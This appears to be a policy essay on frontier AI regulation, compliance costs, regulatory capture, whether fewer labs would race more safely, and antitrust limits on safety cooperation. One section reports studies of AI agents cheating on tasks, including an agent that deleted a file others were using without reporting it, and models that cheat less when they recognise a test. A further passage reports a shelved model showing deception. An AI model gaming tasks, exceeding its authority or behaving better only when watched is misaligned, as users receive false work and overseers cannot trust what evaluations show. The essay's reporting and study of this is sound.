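Both laws use the amount of calculation in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. European Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act*, the provider of any such model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on it, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the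 training content.

The expensive duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the number of companies developing such models at "a handful". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the text of Article 51 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. The article has no revenue test, so a small company whose model crosses the threshold has all of these duties.

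Two exemptions help companies that build on others' models or release their own openly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The exemption for open-source models without systemic risk does not cover a developer that makes money from its model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*. A start-up that gives researchers its model for free but charges businesses for a licence would therefore not qualify.

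California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These heavier duties are aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

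As a rough estimate, if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

| Training compute (operations) | Approximate chip rental | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $140,000 | The EU's basic duties |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | The EU's presumption of systemic risk |
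| 10²⁶ | $140 million | California's rules, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |

These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but they still show why the EU's rules could affect entry more than California's. If the heavier duties cost $5 million, they would add more than a third to the cost of a training run just above the EU's threshold, but less than 4 per cent to one just above California's. The EU's rules also cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

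### How much does compliance cost?

The $5 million is an assumption, and there are few reliable figures for the actual cost. The laws are new. California's has applied for less than a year, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026.

One way to estimate the cost of complying is to list the duties, guess how many hours of work each one takes and multiply by wages. The result depends heavily on the guesses, since "evaluate the model" could mean a week of standard tests or months of work by biologists. Another way is to ask the companies, but those that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate. Either estimate must exclude what a developer would have spent on safety anyway.

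When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. If so, the law adds little to these companies' costs, but a newcomer that crosses the thresholds would have to build the same systems from scratch. The labs' existing practices are their best evidence that the rules are affordable, but they are also a reason to expect the rules to cost a new rival more.

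Still, a rule that binds everyone also stops a less careful competitor from undercutting the labs that already pay for these safeguards.

### The Lords' warning

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) calls this risk "real and growing". It says capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a narrow group of industry experts and begin to share their assumptions. The second route doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

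The peers heard from 41 expert witnesses, but the evidence for regulatory capture was largely opinion, some of it from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, also saw a very serious danger of capture. The UK had hardly any binding rules for AI developers at the time, so these were mostly warnings about the future.

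The committee also examined a possible conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's AI Safety Institute, had invested heavily in AI companies before his appointment. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. The peers saw no suggestion that the investments had affected policy, but they wanted the government to confirm publicly, within six months of such an appointment, that the safeguards were in place.

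Their main recommendation was to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, which the CMA soon endorsed. They wanted the government to make sure that its rules did not stifle developers of low-risk open models, but not to favour open models over closed ones. They also suggested measuring how new policies and standards affect competition, having outsiders challenge the government's thinking, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation. Measuring the effect on competition would be especially useful for safety rules, because the fixed-cost argument depends on numbers that are hard to find.

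But the same committee wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and said it would be naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It thought a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. That May, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, criticised the government for doing too little about both competition in AI and regulatory capture, according to Computer Weekly.

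### Who writes the standards?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading labs a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, he accused a few dominant companies of using fear to gain a say over everyone else's safety standards and to get competition law relaxed. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

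Gomez compared the labs' plans to the history of credit ratings. By his account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three rating agencies in 1975 and never published criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. This history is a good warning against closed lists of evaluators and against letting companies pay for their own grades. But the public suffered because the ratings were too lenient, so it is a poor argument against safety tests.

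Gomez runs a competitor of the labs he accuses, but others share his suspicion. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites an analyst who told the Associated Press that the top companies were using safety to create "a wall or a moat". Mills also describes criticism that a standards body reportedly planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might leave out smaller competitors and open-source developers.

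The labs reply that the rules they support exempt small companies. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt start-ups through a threshold for revenue or research spending. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", referring to annual revenue of $500 million. But WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach that size, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

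Fernandez has the stronger argument on costs. A start-up with revenue of $500 million could afford to pay $5 million for compliance. But the exemption does not address Gomez's complaint about who writes the standards, because a standard can exclude competitors even if it costs little to meet. If the leading labs agreed that a safe developer must always be able to withdraw its model, no open-weight developer could comply, however rich it was. There may be good safety reasons to require this for very dangerous models, but the labs that sell access to closed models should not decide how dangerous a model must be before the requirement applies.

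Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests a compromise. Company leaders had asked the G7 governments to share some oversight with them through a common standards process. Brookings would accept the offer if government and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. Smaller developers would need a place too, because they are the most likely to notice an unnecessary barrier.

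### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is useful evidence of what one leading lab would accept in practice. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translated the company's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that it did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

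Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out its main terms:

- **Coverage.** A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The bill has two tiers of developers and a revenue test of $500 million.
- **Evaluation.** The biggest labs would pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves.
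- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.
- **State laws.** States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. They would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

The court could act only against a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

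Most of this would do little to exclude competitors. Small firms would escape the heaviest duties, unlicensed evaluators would probably be cheap, and one federal law is easier to follow than several state laws. The definition of a frontier model could be a problem, though, because it counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run. A small company that adapts a very large open-weight model might not know whether it is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule largely avoids this problem.

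Safety advocates attacked the draft for being too easy on the labs. Hashim compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and which includes standards and licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators without such standards would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft told the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

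Established firms can benefit from rules that burden their rivals or from rules that are lenient on the firms themselves. The draft fits the second pattern much better. It would let anyone become an evaluator, which avoids half of the problem with the rating agencies, but labs would still pay for their own assessments. Having more evaluators may make this worse, because a lab could more easily replace a strict one.

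### Which designs meet the objection?

A revenue threshold does the most to protect newcomers. If complying costs $5 million and the rule applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, none pays more than 1 per cent of its revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a lab could raise $2 billion from investors, train a very capable model and sell almost nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal to regulate the company rather than the model, for example once its yearly spending on research or computing passes a certain amount. A spending threshold would cover the lab with $2 billion, which can afford to comply, and still exempt an ordinary start-up.

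Compute thresholds work less well alone. They exempt companies that train small models, but they can cover a company with little revenue. They also miss more of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, so someone has to be able to update the rules. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds, whereas Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

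Graduated duties reduce the jump in costs at the threshold. Without them, a company might stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations to save $5 million. California's two tiers are a reasonable start, but they are based on revenue. A better rule for safety would require a cheap screening test from every developer above a fairly low compute threshold, and expensive work only if the test finds signs of a dangerous ability.

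Public testing avoids duplicating the fixed cost of developing a test. Suppose a good test for weapons-related abilities costs $3 million to develop and $50,000 to run. Ten developers that each build their own would spend $30.5 million in total. A public institute that develops the test once and runs it for all ten would spend $3.5 million, and no lab would choose or pay its own examiner. The institute would need enough staff to avoid a queue, since a six-month wait could hurt a start-up more than a fee. It would also need people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the labs, so the Lords' advice on conflicts of interest and outside challenge would apply to it.

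Safety rules remain open to the objection that they protect incumbents if they impose the same duties on every developer, use closed lists of evaluators or adopt standards written by the leading labs. Still, exemptions for small firms should not be absolute. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a company with ten employees trains it. The government could pay to test such a model, but the company should have to keep it off the market until it has adequate safeguards.

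## Would fewer frontier developers be safer?

Competition authorities see it as a drawback when a safety rule keeps newcomers out of the market, but some people who worry about catastrophic harm would see it as a benefit. They argue that labs racing to be first cut back on precautions, that more rivals intensify the race, and that a government can watch three labs more closely than thirty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

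More developers could also increase the danger even without racing. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that if avoiding a disaster takes real caution, every extra developer is another chance for somebody to fail. If each lab independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 4 per cent with two labs and 18 per cent with ten. But Carlsmith adds that the safety of different systems may be correlated. Ten labs that all rely on the same flawed training method may be hardly more dangerous than one.

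The claim that fewer developers would be easier to supervise is plausible because few inspectors understand frontier models. But an official at the EU's AI Office found some large companies slower to share information than smaller ones, so having fewer companies to supervise doesn't guarantee better information about them.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

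A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a team of modest ability can win by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, s. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by µ, however many rivals it has. But it suffers from the extra risk only if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time with n equal teams. Each team therefore loses less by being careless when there are more teams. In equilibrium, s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1. With µ = 1 and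 e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

More realistically, each team might know its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to 1. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1.5 if there are two teams, or by 3 if there are five. The best of two teams has an average capability of 0.67, so the winner's average safety is 0.67/1.5 = 0.44. The best of five has a higher average capability, 0.83, but its average safety is 0.83/3 = 0.28. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five.

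The result changes if skill matters more. At µ = 4, many teams are capable enough to take every precaution and still expect to win. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the share of races in which the winner takes some risk from 14 to 24 per cent, but lowers the average chance of disaster in those races from one in three to one in six. The overall risk falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

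The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, sometimes by a lot. They reduce it only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows just its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to cut the number of teams. Splitting a team, roughly what a competition authority does when it breaks up a company, would help only in very specific situations.

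However, the model assumes much of what supporters of concentration want to prove. In it, a team's only reason to skip a precaution is to beat someone else, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. A real monopolist might skip one to save money, or because other people would suffer most of the harm. The model also has one race with one winner, whereas today's labs release new systems every few months and overtake one another.

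### How much does each extra lab add?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between safety and speed. It finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region".

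Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. Competition authorities are usually suspicious of both reducing the number of firms and subsidizing them publicly.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of each extra lab. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that slows down gives safety research time to catch up, but it may lose a commercial prize to a faster rival. The lab also considers only its own share of the damage its speed might cause.

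In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger, by at least N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π. Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent. The threshold is 5.0 per cent with two labs and 10.6 per cent with four.

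| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on more capable models | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, one common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

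Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would race at the assumed speed, so these results are not forecasts. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. The comparison between the rows is more useful than the individual figures, though it also depends on the assumptions.

The comparison suggests that a merger leaving four labs instead of five would not improve safety, because labs would put as much computing power as they can into the race in either case. Safety would improve if the number fell to three or two. The White House official Ryan Baasch counted at least five frontier labs in March 2026, so an authority would have to approve several mergers before it saw much benefit, and it could not easily reverse them if the theory proved wrong. Gan also tried a version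 in which each extra lab adds a fixed risk of its own. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated.

The fourth row matters most for competition policy. A head start counts for less if customers can easily switch to a better product that arrives later. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a head start lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly more than removing one of the three labs does. Easy switching is a large part of what the authorities mean by contestability, so promoting it might make racing less intense. But a contestable market also attracts entrants, and in the first three rows labs race harder when there are more of them.

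Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms in *Racing to Ruin* and reach a less alarming result. Each firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, but pushing the technology further creates danger. If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, both go at least as far as a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. In several versions of the model, that limit is close to where a monopolist would stop, so the second firm adds little danger.

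In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that two evenly matched firms may pause on their own while their models are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once their models are well ahead of it. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. They always do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

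Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities tends to increase the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that firms need to see each other stop. These results are compatible because a firm has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. What firms can verify about each other may therefore matter as much as the number of firms.

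### What a single lab would get wrong

A lab without rivals would have more time to be careful, but it would not necessarily use that time. Under Gan's formula, a single lab would choose the same pace as the common limit in the table and accept a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is far below 75 per cent, but still an enormous risk to impose on everyone else. The lab accepts it because the model includes only the labs' own potential losses.

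A monopolist can also neglect its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one company that supplies a foundation model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The agencies pay for the damage when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of a safer model. Tsoy considers only fairly minor errors, not catastrophes. For such errors, the paper supports the CMA's claim that competition rewards safety, at least among businesses accountable to customers.

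With only one or two frontier developers, a mistake by one would spread further. This is the NTIA's worry about monoculture, which mainly concerns ordinary failures. If there were several, researchers could also use one lab's model to look for faults in another's.

A more serious objection is that a lab far ahead of everyone else could gain wealth and political influence that elected governments would struggle to check. Having only one company to watch might make supervision easier, but officials could hardly order that company to switch off its models if public services and the armed forces relied on them. With several labs, a government can suspend one model and use another.

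Fewer developers would probably also mean less outside scrutiny. Rival labs are among the few organisations with the skill to find faults in a frontier model, and they have a reason to publicise them. Employees who think their lab is reckless can resign and still work on advanced AI elsewhere, but a monopolist's staff would have no comparable employer to move to.

Keeping the number of developers low would also be hard. Carlsmith expects more and more actors to become able to build powerful systems unless someone actively prevents it. If the United States allowed its labs to merge, they would still compete with Chinese labs. And a policy that favours few labs does not ensure that the careful ones survive. Carlsmith points out that if some developers refuse to cut back on safety, the least cautious developers might end up with the most powerful systems.

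Racing has remedies other than reducing the number of developers. Drug companies also compete to be first, but Carlsmith doubts that this leads to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces keep standards high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could deter a lab from deploying an unsafe system. These remedies address harm to outsiders directly, whereas a merger removes only one of the reasons developers neglect it.

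### Do competing labs sink to the same level?

On at least one measure, some labs' models are safer than others, though one might expect them to be about equally unsafe if competition forced every lab to drop costly precautions. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

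The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
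| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The companies in the table compete for many of the same customers, so competition alone cannot explain such a wide range. The safety of a smaller market would depend a good deal on which labs survived. A market with two labs would look much safer on this test if they were OpenAI and Anthropic than if one was SpaceXAI. But Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so even a single company might not hold all its models to one standard.

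The ranking also depends on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July 2026 and found that all five cheated. The two Claude models tie on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on another benchmark. When peralice added a line to one test telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. A model that recognises tests can look safer than it is, and models may differ in how well they recognise them.

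Cheating also matters to customers, because they receive work that only looks finished. Gray Swan classes it under loss of control, and an agent that oversteps its limits could eventually endanger other people. But a low score is weak evidence that competition encourages developers to take precautions against harms that customers never see.

### One delay and one loosened promise

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The faults reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a lab with several strong rivals did hold back a product on safety grounds. The delay was short, though, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Commercial interest also favoured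 holding the model back, because business customers have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, is evidence that fewer developers would be safer. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Armstrong and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which each team lowers its precautions a little because another has done so. But the clause only permits a future change, so it does not show that OpenAI has released anything more dangerous because of competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence either way on whether voluntary safety measures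 work over the long term.

None of these cases isolates the effect of competition. The labs differ in staff, money, customers and beliefs about risk, and they sell models of different sizes and prices. Without rivals, OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer, or it might have released the model because customers had nowhere else to go. A company that wants to relax a burdensome promise also has a reason to blame its competitors. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to observe the same labs before and after the number of rivals changed, while the technology and the law stayed the same, and frontier AI has always changed too quickly for that.

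An experiment can control more of these conditions but is less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not companies, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone. But the result suggests that a single rival is enough to create pressure to develop unsafely, and that a merger that leaves a strong leader and a struggling follower could make the follower more reckless.

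### A question the authorities have not asked

None of the competition authorities' studies has examined whether fewer frontier developers would be safer. The CMA came closest with its 2023 page on safety, but it did not consider whether the number of developers affects safety. The American, European and Asian studies do not address the question.

An authority judging a merger between two frontier labs would therefore have little of its own work to rely on. The economic models give it a reason to take a safety defence seriously if the merger would leave only two or three labs in the race, but much less reason to believe that the merged company would use the time it gained to take precautions. The authority could ask the labs which safeguards they would add, why they could not add them without merging, and who would check that they had done so.

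## When can rival labs lawfully cooperate on safety?

Two labs that want to race less could agree, without merging, to warn each other about attacks, test each other's models or delay a dangerous release. Competition law permits much of this. It is strictest when rivals agree to hold back a product, though such agreements might do the most for safety.

### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests. Under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output, whatever the competitors' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to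 Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, for instance by leading to a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Both tests require an agreement, so a lab that decides on its own to stop work on a model does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

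State attorneys general, customers and competitors can sue, as can the Justice Department and the FTC. Customers and competitors may recover three times their losses. If customers proved that an unlawful delay had cost them $100 million, the labs would owe $300 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one lab.

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Court rejected this argument without examining whether it was true, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Congress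 had decided that competition serves the public, so companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition in their own industry is too dangerous.

Labs can still mention safety in court, but they have to connect it to competition. They could argue that a joint test makes their models more reliable and therefore better products, but not that racing makes AI dangerous, which is the main reason for slowing down together. American law therefore leaves more room for cooperation on the kind of safety that customers already pay for than for cooperation that mainly protects strangers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought anything. That is possible, but a lab's lawyers could hardly rely on it.

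### Europe hears more reasons

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, restrict competition by their object, and the European Commission can condemn these without proving their effects. But the companies may always try to justify themselves under Article 101(3), even in such cases. They have to show that the agreement:

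- improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit
- restricts competition no more than necessary
- leaves competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The Commission applied these conditions generously in 1999, when it let washing machine makers agree to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. Customers lost some cheap models, but the Commission counted lower electricity bills and less pollution in the agreement's favour. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also accept benefits to society at large, if the product's consumers make up a substantial part of those who benefit. The Commission had environmental and social goals in mind, but the reasoning would suit a joint pause in AI development fairly well, since AI users would be among the victims of a catastrophe.

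The last condition is harder to meet because a pause works only if nearly all the frontier labs take part, and each lab that joins leaves less competition. The labs could reply that they would still compete to sell their existing models.

The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted that some public aims can keep a rule from infringing Article 101(1). In *Wouters* (2002), it upheld a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), it applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. Labs would find it difficult to use these cases to defend an agreed pause, because the Court held in *European Superleague Company* (2023) that this justification is not available for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. In 2008, it had treated a plan by Irish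 beef processors to cut capacity by 25 per cent as such an agreement, although they wanted to rescue an industry in crisis.

The Court has also considered a safety argument much like the American engineers'. Italy had minimum charges for road haulage, set by a body on which the industry was strongly represented, and defended them as a way to keep lorries safe. In *API* (2014), the Court found that a general reference to road safety was not enough to justify the charges, and that they went further than safety required. But it did examine the connection between the charges and safety, which the American court had refused to do for the engineers' code.

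European law therefore gives labs a better chance to justify cooperating on safety, though officials may be sceptical. In September 2026 the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

British law is structured much like Article 101, with two useful differences. For agreements that combat climate change, the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the products covered. Ministers can also exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did for supermarkets during the 2020 pandemic.

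India's Competition Act presumes that agreements between competitors to limit production, supply or "technical development" harm competition. An agreement between labs to pause AI development comes close to fitting this description. Companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the government can exempt a class of companies in the public interest or for state security.

### Five kinds of cooperation

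The table shows how these rules apply to five things rival labs might do. No court has ruled on any of them, so the last two columns are estimates.

| What the labs do | Main legal worry | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share warnings about threats | They reveal product plans | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Usually lawful if limited to what is needed |
| Test each other's models | They get an early look at a rival's product | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Usually lawful with safeguards |
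| Set common safety standards | They exclude rivals or agree not to do better | Rule of reason if the process is fair | Usually lawful if open and voluntary |
| Pause together after a failed test | They restrict output | Serious risk under the per se rule | Probably needs Article 101(3) |
| Stop competing with a rival and help it | A competitor disappears | Serious risk once they agree on terms | Serious risk, or review as a merger |

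### Warnings and tests

The labs already share some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which has grown from four founders to include Amazon and Meta. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deal that all its members had signed by March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what it would cover. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises its three categories as exploitable flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives weapons development, offensive hacking and autonomy as examples of such abilities.

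A lab that warns rivals about a known criminal group reveals little of commercial value, but one that warns them that its new model can design pathogens may also reveal that the model exists and how good it is. Labs can reduce this problem by leaving out release dates and prices, or by sending the warning through an intermediary that removes any details the other labs do not need.

How well the arrangement works is hard to judge from outside, and the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that the core mechanism was in place and that members wanted to share material too sensitive to publish. Three months later, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warned against treating those three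 activities as one. The distinction also matters legally, because telling a rival about an attack is easier to defend than agreeing with that rival on a joint response.

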